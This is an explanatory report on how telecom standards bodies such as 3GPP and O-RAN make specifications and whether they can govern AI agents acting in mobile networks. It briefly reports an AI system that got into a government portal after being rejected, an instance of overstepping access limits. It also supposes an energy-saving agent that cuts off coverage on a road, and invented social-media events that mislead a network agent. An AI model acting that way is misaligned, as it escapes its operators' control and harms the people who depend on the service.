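# Can technical standards bodies govern the safety of autonomous AI agents in networks?

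## What are telecom standards bodies and network AI agents?

A telecom standards body is an organisation whose members agree on technical specifications for communications networks. A specification states, in checkable terms, what a product or interface must do. Shared specifications allow a phone from Seoul to work in Lisbon, even if its maker has never dealt with the manufacturer of the base stations there. The bodies usually decide by consensus, meaning agreement without sustained objection. Suppliers test their equipment against the specifications before operators install it.

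An AI agent is software that interprets a goal, plans, and acts through tools or other agents. Recent ones usually run on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Mobile operators have begun to use agents in live networks to diagnose faults, change settings and coordinate repairs. Most specifications for the equipment these agents control predate the agents.

### The parts of a mobile network

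The radio access network (RAN) consists of the base stations and their software. Each base station serves one or more cells, which are the areas its antennas cover. The RAN connects to the core network, which checks subscribers' identities and routes their data. Management systems collect alarms and measurements from both networks, and engineers use these systems to change settings. Cables and routers, known as the transport network, connect these parts.

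When someone switches on a 5G phone, the phone picks up the signal of a nearby cell and sends a registration request. The base station forwards the request to the Access and Mobility Management Function, one of the core's network functions (units that each have one defined job). Other core functions then check the credentials on the SIM card against the subscriber's record. To load a web page, the phone also needs a data session. The Session Management Function sets one up and chooses a User Plane Function, which carries the data between the base station and the internet. If the user takes a train, one base station hands the connection to the next, and the core redirects the data to the new base station.

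The management systems take no part in that exchange, but they affect it, since changing a cell's power or antenna tilt affects every phone in the cell. Software can also act from inside the network. Ameur, Mekrache and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* that core functions already communicate through standardised web-style interfaces, which makes them a natural place to connect an agent. On the radio side, the RAN Intelligent Controller is a platform for third-party optimisation software. It hosts xApps, which work in loops of about 10 milliseconds to a second, and rApps, which work more slowly.

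### The bodies that write the specifications

The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency whose members are states, is the only relevant body based on a treaty. Its standardisation sector, ITU-T, publishes Recommendations on subjects from telephone numbering to optical cables. These are voluntary unless a country writes them into national law.

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) is an organisation that EU law recognises as a source of European standards, though companies make up much of its membership. 3GPP is a partnership between ETSI and six counterparts in the United States, China, India, Japan and South Korea. Engineers from member companies write 3GPP's specifications for each mobile generation, now including 6G, and the partner organisations publish them as their own standards.

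Industry consortia have no such official standing. Operators founded the O-RAN ALLIANCE in 2018 to specify open interfaces inside the radio network, so that they could combine equipment from different suppliers. The alliance designed the RAN Intelligent Controller. TM Forum, whose members include operators and their software suppliers, concentrates on management systems. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, lobbies governments and runs shared schemes, such as those for device identity numbers and equipment security assessments. The operator-led NGMN Alliance publishes requirements that it hopes the other bodies will adopt, but sets no standards itself.

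The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which fits none of these descriptions well, maintains the internet's basic protocols. It has no formal membership, and anyone can take part as an individual.

### One failing cell, handled three ways

Suppose a cell starts dropping calls. The oldest kind of automation is a fixed rule, such as one that restarts the radio unit if dropped calls stay above a threshold for ten minutes, then opens a repair ticket if the restart fails. An engineer can read the rule and predict exactly what it will do, but it works only for causes its writer foresaw. If the fault is in the cable between the base station and the core, the script restarts a working radio, cuts off whoever was still connected, and doesn't fix the fault. NGMN Alliance's *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026) describes how staff usually then have to reassess the problem, rework the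 procedure or write another script. Automation in one part of the network also coordinates poorly with automation elsewhere.

Engineers train a machine-learning function on past measurements, and it may detect a failing amplifier hours before any call drops. No one wrote the rule it applies, so engineers judge it by its error rate. Its output still has a fixed form, such as a probability of failure or a new value for one setting. A person or a conventional program determines what happens next.

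A language-model agent receives an objective instead, such as restoring service in the area. In the NGMN Alliance's worked example, a customer's complaint reaches a supervisory agent, which assigns the diagnosis to an agent for the radio network. The radio agent divides the work among sub-agents and returns a probable cause, but with limited confidence, so the supervisor calls on an agent for the core network. If the two agents report different causes and propose conflicting repairs, the supervisor resolves the conflict. The agents can test a repair on a digital twin, a software model of the network, before applying it to the live network. If the repair needs a new part, an engineer goes to the site.

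The agent chooses the order of those steps itself. Given a similar complaint a week later, it could run different queries and make a different repair, and its possible actions are limited only by the tools and permissions the operator has granted. An engineer can check a script by reading it from end to end, and a fixed model by measuring its error rate on past faults, but these methods are of limited use for an agent that makes its own plans.

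The NGMN Alliance's definition of an AI agent is somewhat broader than the one above. It covers "autonomous or semi-autonomous" software that perceives, reasons, decides or recommends, acts, and learns over time, so it includes agents that only advise engineers. The alliance also distinguishes intents from goals. An intent is the operator's statement of a desired result, such as keeping delay at 15 milliseconds, without specifying how to achieve it. The agent derives its own short-lived goals from the intent, and these change with network conditions. The alliance expects agents to use existing scripts, models and rApps as tools rather than replace them, so all three kinds of automation might be used on the same failing cell.

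### Autonomy levels, and where operators stand

In 2019, TM Forum introduced a scale for how far a network runs itself, from level 0 (manual) to level 5 (fully autonomous), and 3GPP has since built the idea into its specifications. 3GPP's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels* bases the level on who performs five kinds of task: awareness (collecting information), analysis (finding the cause of a problem), decision (choosing the remedy), execution (carrying it out) and intent handling. 3GPP's *Concepts and background* defines intent handling as translating what the operator or customer wants into detailed operations and reporting whether the network delivered it.

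| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1 | Shared | Shared | People | People | People |
| 2 | System | Shared | Shared | People | People |
| 3 | System | System | Shared | Shared | People |
| 4 | System | System | System | System | Shared |
| 5 | System | System | System | System | System |

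Operators are now attempting the step from level 3 to level 4, where the system chooses the remedy. Under 3GPP's rules, a decision reviewed by a human still overrides the system's at every level. Accounts of level 5 differ. Telecoms Tech News (2026) says the system sets its own intents, whereas under 3GPP's definition an operator or a customer still sets the intent and the system only interprets it. This difference is important to anyone worried about machines that choose their own objectives.

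The NGMN Alliance reported in August 2026 that most operators were at level 2 or 3 and hoped to reach level 4 in the most valuable scenarios over the next few years. Announcements of level 4 can make operators seem more advanced than they are, because TM Forum awards the level for one job in one part of a network, not for the whole network. By June 2026, TM Forum had made 40 such awards to 17 operators, Telecoms Tech News reports, while only 21% of respondents to a TM Forum survey put their overall operations at level 3 or higher.

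Even the overall figures may overstate how automated networks are. In Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026), Kailem Anderson of Blue Planet says that one extremely large North American carrier privately admits to being between levels 1 and 2. Blue Planet sells automation software, so it has an interest in portraying carriers as behind, but self-reported levels still deserve some suspicion.

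The scale records only who does the work. 3GPP's table also has no column for how much damage a mistake could do, so an agent that balances traffic between two cells and one that reconfigures the core could both be at level 4. A member's article for TM Forum proposes tying autonomy to the possible damage instead. Agents would only advise on high-risk changes to the core, and would act alone only when a change is low-risk and reversible, such as load balancing.

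### What agents already do without approval

Agents that act without people are still a longer-term ambition for most of the industry. Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, describes today's typical agents as analysing data, finding faults and recommending repairs. Some operators have gone further.

Australia's national broadband company, nbn, uses an agent on its fixed wireless network, which serves 800,000 homes and businesses. The agent deals with atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals and slows customers' connections. It predicts the loss of quality, isolates the cause, chooses a countermeasure, applies it, and reverses it if necessary. Ericsson (2026), which supplied the system, says the agent does this "without human intervention in the standard operational flow", but its announcement does not specify what falls outside that flow or how often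 that happens. TM Forum validated the system at level 4 for that single service.

Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian has been live in Germany since November 2025. One agent searches public sources, including social media, for coming events and estimates their size. A second checks whether nearby antennas can carry the expected traffic, and a third reallocates resources or changes configurations (Geelen, 2026, *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience*, and an earlier announcement by Geelen). In its first month, the system triggered more than 100 corrective actions on its own at Christmas markets. For Carnival in February 2026, it checked 611 mobile sites around about 130 events in advance. Five sites reached peak load, and the system adjusted them during the events. Neither announcement lists the changes that an engineer must approve first.

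Both accounts come from companies with a product or reputation to promote, and neither includes a count of wrong or harmful actions. They do show that agents now change live networks by themselves, though the tasks are narrow and the changes look fairly easy to undo.

### Safety, security, reliability and interoperability

In this report, agent safety means that an agent does not cause serious harm through error, misuse, conflict with other agents or pursuit of unintended goals. The worst harm in a phone network is probably an outage that stops people from reaching emergency services.

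Security is protection against deliberate attack. RAN Guardian takes in material from social media, so somebody might invent a street festival to draw network capacity away from another district. The system verifies what it gathers, and how well it detects deliberate falsehoods is a security question. Reliability means doing the same job dependably over time. Interoperability means products from different makers work together across a shared interface.

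An agent could have all three of these properties and still be unsafe. For example, an agent told to save energy might hold valid credentials, never crash, and send commands that every base station accepts. It could still switch off a cell at night because the cell has carried no traffic for an hour, even though no other cell covers that stretch of mountain road. The operator's instructions didn't mention keeping the road covered, which any engineer would have taken for granted. Conversely, an unreliable agent may be quite safe if it hands control back to an engineer cleanly each time it fails.

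Companies do not always separate these ideas. Ericsson treats safety and reliability as a single challenge and calls for guardrails that prevent actions capable of causing outages or regulatory breaches. Such guardrails help most against actions that someone anticipated, but agents sometimes take actions that no one did. Pearce cites an AI system that got into an Australian government portal after the portal rejected its first request.

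Telecom specifications work best for what crosses an interface. A tester can send a message to a base station, compare the reply with the specification, and pass or fail the product. Networks still suffer outages, but this method has let equipment from rival manufacturers carry billions of people's calls. The command that shuts down the mountain cell would pass such a test because it is valid. Whether it was the right command depends on who is on the road that night, what other agents are doing, and what the operator would have wanted. It is therefore unclear whether standards, which govern interfaces and equipment well, can also govern behaviour.

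## How is a telecom standard made, who decides, and how long does it take?

Whether standards can govern an agent's behaviour depends partly on how standards bodies reach decisions. 3GPP is the first body to study because its specifications define most of the network functions that agents would control. Companies write those specifications in large meetings, where a few companies can delay a decision for months.

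### From a company's proposal to a release

3GPP isn't a legal entity, and a company takes part by joining one of its seven regional partners, according to 3GPP's *Working Procedures* (2025). Three technical groups cover the radio network (RAN), services and overall architecture (SA), and core network protocols (CT). Each holds a plenary meeting every quarter, and numbered working groups write the text between meetings. SA1 handles requirements, SA2 architecture and SA3 security.

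Suppose a supplier wants 6G networks to check which AI agent sent a command before carrying it out. The supplier starts with a contribution, a numbered document that argues for a change or proposes wording. If the subject is new, at least four members must add their names in support and should then help with the drafting. An item that makes no progress for about six months is considered for cancellation, so an idea needs sponsors who keep sending people to meetings.

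A large subject normally begins as a study item, which produces a technical report. The report describes the problems, compares candidate solutions and recommends some of them, but nobody has to implement them. If the plenary wants to go further, it opens a work item, which produces a new technical specification or amends an existing one for suppliers to build to.

Specification work runs in three stages. Stage 1 covers what the service must do. For the supplier's idea, this might be one sentence requiring the network to be able to identify an agent. Stage 2 covers the architecture, including which network function checks the agent's identity and where the agent's credentials come from. In stage 3, engineers define the messages field by field.

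Once a draft is stable, the plenary puts it under change control. Anyone who wants to alter it must then submit a change request showing the exact words to add or delete. Rivals often submit overlapping requests. 3GPP's *Tdoc List* (2026), the log of documents for SA3's February meeting in Goa, records five from Huawei, Ericsson and the Chinese supplier CATT about the length of security parameters in one specification. The group merged them into a single request, which it then agreed to.

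A release is the set of specifications that 3GPP completes by a given date. Each stage of a release has a freeze, after which members may correct errors but not add features. The last freeze covers the machine-readable code that programmers use to build the interfaces. Under 3GPP's procedures, the seven partner organisations should publish the specifications without changing the technical content.

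### Agreement without objection

The chair of a 3GPP meeting tests for consensus by asking whether anyone objects, and silence counts as agreement. Under 3GPP's working methods, a proposal up for decision by email also passes automatically if nobody comments in the time allowed.

When somebody does object, the participants usually talk it over, often in the corridor, and come back with a revised document. The chair may ask for a show of hands to gauge opinion, but this is not a vote. At a meeting in Goa, ten organisations wanted to delete the 6G security study's annex on possible attackers, and nine wanted to keep it. The group postponed the decision and asked Ericsson to bring an example to the next meeting.

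An objector can also record dissent without blocking the decision. School of Specs' *What it did, and what the record will not say*, part of an online course on reading standards documents, describes one such case from the SA plenary of June 2026. The meeting report lists the objection next to the decision, with no reasons and no count of how many were on each side.

If a small minority will not give way, the chair can declare a working agreement. The majority's approach then goes ahead provisionally, and 3GPP publishes the agreement on its website. Any member can challenge it up to seven days before the next suitable meeting, which forces a formal vote. The agreement stands if at least 71% of the votes cast are in favour. Otherwise, the group must reverse every change it made based on the agreement.

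The chair can also call a vote without first declaring a working agreement. The threshold is again 71% of votes cast, not counting abstentions, and at least 30% of eligible members must take part if the ballot is held at a meeting. The chair frames the question and, when there are two options, picks which one the group votes on first. This gives the chair some power, because the group votes on the second option only if the first fails.

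Votes on working agreements are rare. 3GPP's public record, *TSG Working Agreements*, lists 59 agreements from August 2011 to August 2024, not counting one duplicate. Nobody challenged 37 of them, 14 ended in a compromise or with one side withdrawing, and eight went to a vote. The majority's position survived only three of those votes, so a chair's impression of a clear majority can be wrong. In 2019, for example, the RAN plenary approved three change requests over the sustained objection of two companies, and a vote later overturned the decision. Most majorities aren't necessarily weak, though, because members presumably force a vote only when they expect to do well.

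Compromise can also produce odd results. In 2014, a working group settled one radio requirement by averaging all the companies' proposed figures, then averaging the result with the second least stringent figure. This is probably harmless for a radio tolerance, but it would make less sense for a limit on what an agent may do to a live network.

### The question SA3 did not answer

Phones constantly measure their radio conditions, and operators want to train AI models on those measurements. In 2025, RAN2, the working group for radio protocols, asked SA3 about user consent for collecting this data.

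By SA3's October meeting in Wuhan, a draft answer, 3GPP's *Reply LS on User consent for Data collection at the UE* (2025), had reached revision 25, according to its file name. The draft contains competing options. Users could switch off collection on the phone, or the network could reuse the consent it already records for an older measurement scheme. The draft also contains the line "SA3 could not reach consensus and will continue the discussion".

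Members brought ten draft replies to the next meeting, in Dallas in November. The chair asked whether members supported a single sentence stating that an operator's authority to process data as part of providing network services currently rests on its arrangements with subscribers, such as contracts. 3GPP's *Meeting Report for TSG SA WG3 meeting* (2025) lists 17 organisations in favour, including AT&T, Vodafone, Ericsson, Nokia, Huawei and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The phone makers Apple, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo objected.

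The chair then tried a narrower version, which described only what operators understood the position to be, but Google and Samsung joined the objectors. The chair next proposed telling RAN2 that SA3 had no consensus. The French operator Orange rejected that as well. The group "noted" the reply, which in 3GPP means it filed the document without acting on it.

In Goa three months later, the chair again declared that there was no consensus, and Orange again opposed sending a letter saying so. The group noted RAN2's question too. By then 3GPP had completed Release 19, which the question belonged to.

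Seventeen out of 21 is 81%, well above the threshold for a formal vote, although a show of hands is not a ballot and some of those 17 may not have had voting rights that week. This looks like the kind of situation working agreements are meant for, but the record shows neither a working agreement nor a vote. One plausible reason is that members can settle the text by voting, but they cannot make Apple put a feature in its phones. Reaching consensus is slow, but the group learns from it whether the companies that have to build something are willing to.

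The dispute was also about whether to ask people before collecting their data, a fairly simple and old question that plenty of law already covers. The behaviour of agents that plan for themselves is a newer subject and much harder to define. At the same Goa meeting, Nokia, Ericsson, Huawei, ZTE, China Telecom and the Indian university IIT Bombay proposed adding AI security to the 6G security study. The group merged their proposals into one document and then noted it, with no reason recorded in the log.

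3GPP has other ways out of a deadlock. A plenary can close a subject, as the SA plenary did with phone-side AI data collection for the current 5G release. InterDigital's *Add conclusions for Key Issues #1 and #2* (2026) quotes the plenary's instruction and proposes ending the related security work without a specification. Members can also postpone the choice. The analyst firm ABI Research reports that they disagreed over two designs for building AI into the 6G core and approved both for parallel study.

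### How the IETF and ITU-T decide

The IETF has no formal membership, so it has no list of voters and cannot hold a vote as 3GPP does. Its motto is "rough consensus and running code". School of Specs' *The IETF, and reading the record* describes rough consensus as the chair's judgement about whether the group has heard, understood and answered an objection, rather than a count of the people on each side.

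According to RFC 7282, the IETF's own explanation of rough consensus, a hundred people in favour and five against might not be enough if the five have found a flaw that nobody has dealt with. There might even be rough consensus with only five in favour and a hundred against, provided the hundred have no unanswered technical objection. This protects the group against a company that fills the room with its own staff, but it also puts a great deal of trust in the chair.

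An IETF chair facing SA3's dispute could have let the group overrule the phone makers only if it had addressed their objections, even with 17 supporters on the other side.

ITU-T chooses how to approve a text based on its subject, and most technical Recommendations go through the Alternative Approval Process. Once a study group considers a text ready, ITU-T posts it online for four weeks and approves it if no one sends a substantive comment. ITU's *Executive Summary* of security work for June 2026 lists a framework for managing pools of cryptographic keys under this process.

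Texts with policy or regulatory implications go through the Traditional Approval Process. ITU-T consults its member states for at least three months, and at least 70% of those that reply must support considering the text. The study group can then approve the text only if no member state at the meeting objects. A purely technical format for agents' messages would probably qualify for the faster route. A rule that operators must keep emergency calls working whatever their agents decide looks regulatory, and a single government could block it under the traditional process.

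### The calendar for 6G agents

3GPP's work on agents in 6G began in late 2024, when SA1 started collecting use cases. The resulting report, TR 22.870, contains more than 200. According to Jain and Chen (2026), in *3GPP Release 20*, 28% of contributions at one SA1 meeting during the study were about AI, and only general system and operational matters had as large a share. The table combines Jain and Chen's dates for the studies with the final schedule for Release 21, the first 6G release. Lipford (2026) set out that schedule after the June plenaries, in *June 3GPP meetings mark beginning of 6G era for public safety*.

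| Work | Began | Finished or due |
|---|---|---|
| Use-case study (TR 22.870) | Late 2024 | March 2026 |
| Architecture study | Third quarter of 2025 | March 2027 |
| Requirements specification (stage 1) | March 2026 | March 2027 |
| Protocol studies | Second quarter of 2026 | September 2027 |
| Architecture specification (stage 2) | After the architecture study | June 2028 |
| Protocol specifications (stage 3) | After the protocol studies | December 2028 |
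| Code freeze | | March 2029 |

The steps overlap, but each depends on the one before. Protocol studies usually trail the architecture by about six months. The study of AI protocols was approved only in June 2026, when the architecture report was about half finished. Separate studies of 6G security and network management run until June 2027.

The plan has held so far. In June 2025, 3GPP's *Highlights Issue 10* (2025) projected a code freeze no earlier than March 2029, and a year later the plenaries set the freeze for that month. If nothing slips, getting from the first use cases to usable code will take more than four years. Suppliers must then build and test the equipment.

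AI developers work much faster. When the use-case study began, Anthropic's leading model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Within about a year the company had released Claude 3.7, 4 and 4.5, while OpenAI had gone from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Both companies have since replaced those models, and the first 6G specifications are still more than two years away. At three numbered versions a year, Anthropic would release about a dozen between the first use cases and the code freeze.

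The comparison is a little unfair to 3GPP, because version numbers are partly marketing and a good interface doesn't need to change whenever the software behind it does. A message field that identifies an agent should work as well with a model from 2029 as with one from 2024. The gap matters more for anything that depends on what agents can do, such as a list of likely attacks or a judgement about which decisions need a human. SA1 collected its use cases while agents were far less capable than they will be when the networks open.

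3GPP can move faster when it adds to an existing system. The current 5G release should take two years to go from its requirements freeze in June 2025 to its code freeze in June 2027. Operators are moving faster still. Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian agent was already changing live radio sites in Germany in late 2025, so agents will have been working in networks for more than three years when the first 6G specifications arrive. Standards are slow outside telecoms too, and the European standards for AI products are also running late.

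### Who is in the room

About 400 people took part in the RAN plenary in June 2026, more than 375 in the SA plenary and more than 250 in the CT plenary. According to Lipford, most participants represent operators, suppliers and manufacturers, or the general public through government agencies. Lipford's employer, the FirstNet Authority, instead represents American police, fire and ambulance services, and attends because Congress requires it to.

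The plenaries mostly deal with what the working groups send them. School of Specs' *What a plenary is* counted 62 sources of documents at the June SA plenary, and the five that submitted the most were all working groups. Anyone who wants to shape a specification therefore has to take part earlier, when a working group such as SA3 is debating the wording.

Taking part is expensive. A member gains the right to vote by attending two ordinary face-to-face meetings, and loses it after missing three in a row. At a face-to-face meeting, only people in the room may vote or raise an objection. Someone following SA3's consent dispute would have had to travel to Wuhan, Dallas and Goa within five months. The Goa meeting alone used about 900 document numbers, including revisions. SA3 is only one of more than a dozen working groups, and members also pay fees to their regional organisation.

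Large companies can afford this, and they can also multiply their votes. Each member has one vote, but a corporate group may enrol several subsidiaries through different regional organisations. Since February 2024, no group has been able to cast more than 16 votes in a ballot, or more than eight through any one organisation. Members probably adopted the cap because they saw concentrated voting power as a danger. A group with 16 votes can still block a proposal alone if 55 members vote, because the other 39 votes fall just short of the 71% needed to pass it.

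National influence is harder to judge. Under rules 3GPP adopted in February 2025, a working group's chair and two vice-chairs may not all come from companies headquartered in the same region, unless no one else stands. A Chinese or American firm therefore cannot count as European by putting forward a European subsidiary. The posts are fairly mixed. An Intel engineer chairs the SA plenary, and SA3 re-elected vice-chairs from NTT Docomo of Japan and OPPO of China at its Dallas meeting.

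In the SA3 records examined here, members' positions followed their place in the market more closely than their country. In the consent dispute, Apple sided with three Chinese phone makers, while Huawei sided with American and European operators. All six objectors make phones, though so do Huawei and Lenovo, which supported the first sentence. In Goa, China Mobile joined Verizon, AT&T, Vodafone and other operators in proposals for detecting suspicious events in the core network. Other proposals there had only Chinese backers, such as one on "security visibility" from Huawei, China Mobile and ZTE that the group didn't get round to discussing. These records cover only two meetings of one working group, so they can't rule out national strategy, which may matter more in fights over architecture or patents.

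Neither show of hands included a consumer or privacy organisation, even though SA3 was arguing about what phone users had agreed to. Specialist AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic were also missing, although Google was there. No rule keeps them out, as any organisation can apply to a regional partner. But 3GPP has a special category of partner for bodies that offer "market advice" and none for bodies that represent the public. Outsiders can also send letters, but this doesn't let them object when the chair asks for objections. The June SA plenary dealt with 18 letters from other groups and organisations and sent two, according to School of Specs' *What SA#112 decided*.

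Defenders of the system reply that its participants know how networks work. Rivals also have good reason to check each other's text. When Nokia proposed updates to three encryption specifications, CHTTL, the research arm of Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom, submitted corrections to all three, and SA3 merged them in before agreeing the updates in Goa. A committee of outside experts might well have missed those errors. The right to object also restrains the largest companies. Ericsson, Nokia and Huawei sell much of the world's network equipment, but they and their biggest customers could not get one sentence adopted over the objections of four phone makers.

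This is a good defence of 3GPP when it makes interfaces, where the main danger is a specification that favours one company or doesn't work. It is weaker for safety, because objections can stop protective measures as easily as self-serving ones. In Goa, Samsung and SK Telecom proposed studying how to protect the information a base station broadcasts before a phone connects, which fake base stations can imitate. Huawei and Qualcomm objected, and the group noted the proposal without agreeing to it. The objectors may have had good reasons, as an earlier three-year study had covered similar ground and Qualcomm wanted the issue included in some form. But they did not have to show that phones were safe without such protection. When consensus fails, the specification stays as it was, which for AI agents usually means it contains no rule.

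Governments can get around this by taking part directly or by legislating. Several send their own specialists, and in Goa the US National Security Agency was among the backers of a successful proposal on collecting data for security monitoring. Under 3GPP's procedures, a regulatory requirement particular to one country or region must go into the specifications as an option, and the technical groups should not debate whether to include it. A government that wanted network agents to have an off switch could require one by law, and 3GPP's members would then have to include it for that country, even if they disagreed.

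## What do existing standards fix about AI in networks, and what do they leave open?

3GPP will not finish its first 6G specifications until 2029, but it and the O-RAN ALLIANCE have already published rules for machine learning in 5G networks. Engineers wrote these rules mostly for models that predict a number or recommend a setting, rather than for agents that make plans. The rules still matter for agents, which will use such models as tools and change many of the same settings. They also show how standards bodies have dealt so far with software whose behaviour nobody can predict by reading it.

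### Predictions for the core network

In 2017, 3GPP added the Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF) to its design for the 5G core. The NWDAF collects data from other core functions and management systems, and returns statistics or predictions on request. Taksande, Kiran and colleagues (2025), in *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced*, describe its two parts, one that trains models and one that runs them on live data. Each kind of analysis has a standard identifier, so one supplier's equipment can request it from another's. Xin and Kim, in *AI in 6G network*, count 23 kinds in Release 19, including analysis of how phones move and of signalling storms, in which a flood of control messages overloads the network.

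When a customer starts a video call, for example, the Policy Control Function, another part of the core, must choose quality settings for the connection. In earlier releases, it chose settings, requested a report from the NWDAF on how well the service was running, and adjusted them, often several times. Since Release 19, it can get a prediction of suitable settings at the start.

3GPP defines how other network functions request a prediction from the Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF) and how it replies. The NWDAF's supplier designs the model, and the supplier of the Policy Control Function decides how much weight to give the prediction. According to Xin and Kim, who work for Samsung, other functions mostly use the NWDAF's output only to assist their own decisions. This gives customers some protection, because a bad prediction has to pass through a conventional function before it affects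 them, but the protection is weak if that function adopts whatever it receives. The NWDAF is also optional, so an operator can run a standard 5G core without one.

### A model's life under TS 28.105

3GPP's most detailed rules for machine learning are in TS 28.105, which ETSI publishes in Europe as *5G; Management and orchestration; Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2025). They govern exchanges between two systems. One, typically the operator's, requests things such as a new model or a test, and the other, typically a supplier's, fulfills these requests.

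To start training, the operator's system states the model's purpose, such as analysing coverage problems, and may offer training data and specify the accuracy it needs. The supplier's system can use all, some or none of that data. In testing, the model runs on data not used in training and gets a score from 0 to 100 on a measure such as accuracy. The supplier can try the model in an emulated network before loading it into the live one. The live model's performance may decline as traffic changes, so the operator can set a threshold that triggers retraining.

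In 3GPP specifications, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. In TS 28.105, "shall" usually applies to a capability. For example, a supplier's testing system shall let the operator request a test of a particular model and shall be able to report how the model performed. But the operator doesn't have to request a test. 3GPP also sets no minimum score, so a supplier could comply with a model that scored poorly, provided its system could report the score.

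3GPP's definitions describe a model's algorithm as "proprietary and not in scope for standardization". Suppliers also choose the format of the training data and detailed test results, and how a model is loaded. The system that trained a model may also test it.

Some of the mandatory reporting is useful for safety. The supplier's system must be able to list the equipment and settings that a model controls and the measurements it is meant to improve, and to report the actions that followed from the model's output. An engineer investigating a failed cell could learn that a model was involved, but perhaps not why it produced that output, because 3GPP only recommends that suppliers provide explanations.

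These details come from the October 2025 edition. 3GPP has since revised the accompanying data model, apparently only slightly. One update, *Replace TS28105_AiMlNrm.yaml with the latest version in R19* (ruiyue, 2026), added five lines and removed ten.

### Intents, autonomy levels and two broader frameworks

TS 28.312 covers intents, which are the operator's statements of a desired result. The first version dates from June 2022, according to a presentation by 3GPP (2024), and ETSI published an April 2026 edition as *LTE; 5G; Management and orchestration; Intent driven management services for mobile networks* (2026). According to the text reproduced in itecspec's *4.2 Intent driven management*, the operator's system can modify, suspend or delete an intent, or check its state. The system that receives the intent works out how to act on it.

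An intent can limit behaviour if the operator writes a limit into it. Xin and Kim define the intents under study for 6G to include constraints as well as goals. An operator could request a 10% energy saving on condition that no road loses coverage, which would protect the mountain road in the earlier example. But a standard format for intents can't supply a condition the operator forgot.

The autonomy levels in TS 28.100 restrict a network even less, since they show only who does the work. They give human decisions priority, but this helps only while somebody is reviewing.

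ETSI's zero-touch management group has designed an architecture for networks that need little human work. Each part of the network, such as the radio or the core, has its own automated control loops, and a further layer coordinates services across them. The group's report on intents, *Zero-touch network and Service Management (ZSM); Intent-driven autonomous networks; Generic aspects* (ETSI, 2023), carries a notice that it represents the views of the members who took part, not necessarily those of all ETSI members. The group also keeps in touch with 3GPP. *AI/ML Management* (Al-Kanani and Yao, 2025), presented at a joint workshop in July 2025, contains the same steps from training to live use as TS 28.105.

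ITU-T's Recommendation Y.3172, from 2019, divides machine learning in a network into standard stages, from collecting data to acting on the result. It includes a sandbox for testing models away from live traffic and a stage where the operator can apply rules to a model's output, though the operator has to write those rules.

### An energy-saving model in O-RAN

The O-RAN ALLIANCE's specifications allow independent software to change the settings of a live radio network. *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (I, Xu et al., 2026) follows an energy-saving model through this process. The radio unit in the example uses massive MIMO, which means its antenna array has many radio channels (say, 64) and can use them to serve several phones at once. Active channels use electricity, so the operator wants to switch some off when traffic is light without degrading the service.

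The RAN Intelligent Controller has two parts, a slower one that hosts rApps and a faster one that hosts xApps. An rApp first registers its trained model with the slower part over the R1 interface. The alliance standardises how rApps access this registration service and other services for managing models. The rApp's developer chooses the model type, training data and objective.

The rApp then uses the model to calculate how far the array can shrink while still meeting the service requirements. The result might be that 32 channels are enough between one and five in the morning. The slower part of the controller sends this limit to the faster part as a policy over the A1 interface. The alliance standardises the policy message, but the model produces the figure of 32, and no A1 rule covers whether that is enough.

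Within that limit, an xApp uses current radio measurements to choose a configuration, perhaps 40 channels at first and 32 an hour later. The E2 interface carries both the measurements and the xApp's change requests in standard formats. The xApp's developer decides how to balance energy against service quality and how quickly to restore channels when traffic rises.

The distributed unit, a computer that handles much of the base station's signal processing, receives the request and applies the change to the radio unit over another standard interface, Open Fronthaul. The distributed unit also keeps control of scheduling, deciding which phone transmits in each fraction of a millisecond. This limits the xApp, but the limit exists because a round trip to the controller can take longer than the time available for a scheduling decision, not because of a safety rule.

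Finally, measurements of energy use and service quality return to the operator's management system over O1. The operator decides how much loss of quality to accept for a given energy saving, and whether the model needs an update. I and colleagues add that if the model, the controller and the radio equipment come from different suppliers, the operator also has to check which version of the model is in use after an update or a rollback.

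| Interface | What O-RAN standardises | What the developer or operator decides |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Access to model registration and management | The model, its training data and its objective |
| A1 | The policy message | The limit in the policy |
| E2 | Measurements and control requests | The configuration within the limit |
| Open Fronthaul | The link to the radio unit | The internal design of each unit |
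| O1 | Performance monitoring | Acceptable quality, and when to update the model |

The A1 limit in this example is the output of another model, the rApp's, so it may not be a reliable safeguard. If that model underestimates demand at night, the xApp can stay within the limit and still leave people without service. The O1 measurements might not reveal the problem quickly, because a phone that has lost coverage cannot report poor quality to the cell it has lost. The average for phones that are still connected could look fine. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a further risk, which is that another supplier's app may be adjusting the same cell for a different purpose.

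### Why the algorithms stay open

3GPP and the O-RAN ALLIANCE both specify where a model runs, which messages it exchanges and how an operator manages it, but they leave the algorithm and the quality of its decisions to the companies involved. This division predates their work on AI, as base station suppliers have long written their own scheduling software. Standards bodies specify an algorithm when both ends of a link must run the same one, as with encryption, because a phone could not otherwise decode what the network sends. But two suppliers' equipment can work together without using the same energy-saving method.

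Competition is part of the reason O-RAN did not standardise the algorithm. Before O-RAN, networks already had automatic optimisation, but the algorithm usually ran inside the equipment supplier's own software. An operator could set a target but had little control over how the base station met it. Chih-Lin I and colleagues explain that O-RAN's founders wanted operators to be able to choose the algorithm as well, so the alliance standardised the host and its interfaces and let independent developers supply the algorithms. Chih-Lin I works for China Mobile, one of the five founding operators, so this is an insider's account. If the alliance had standardised the algorithm too, those developers would have had little left to compete on.

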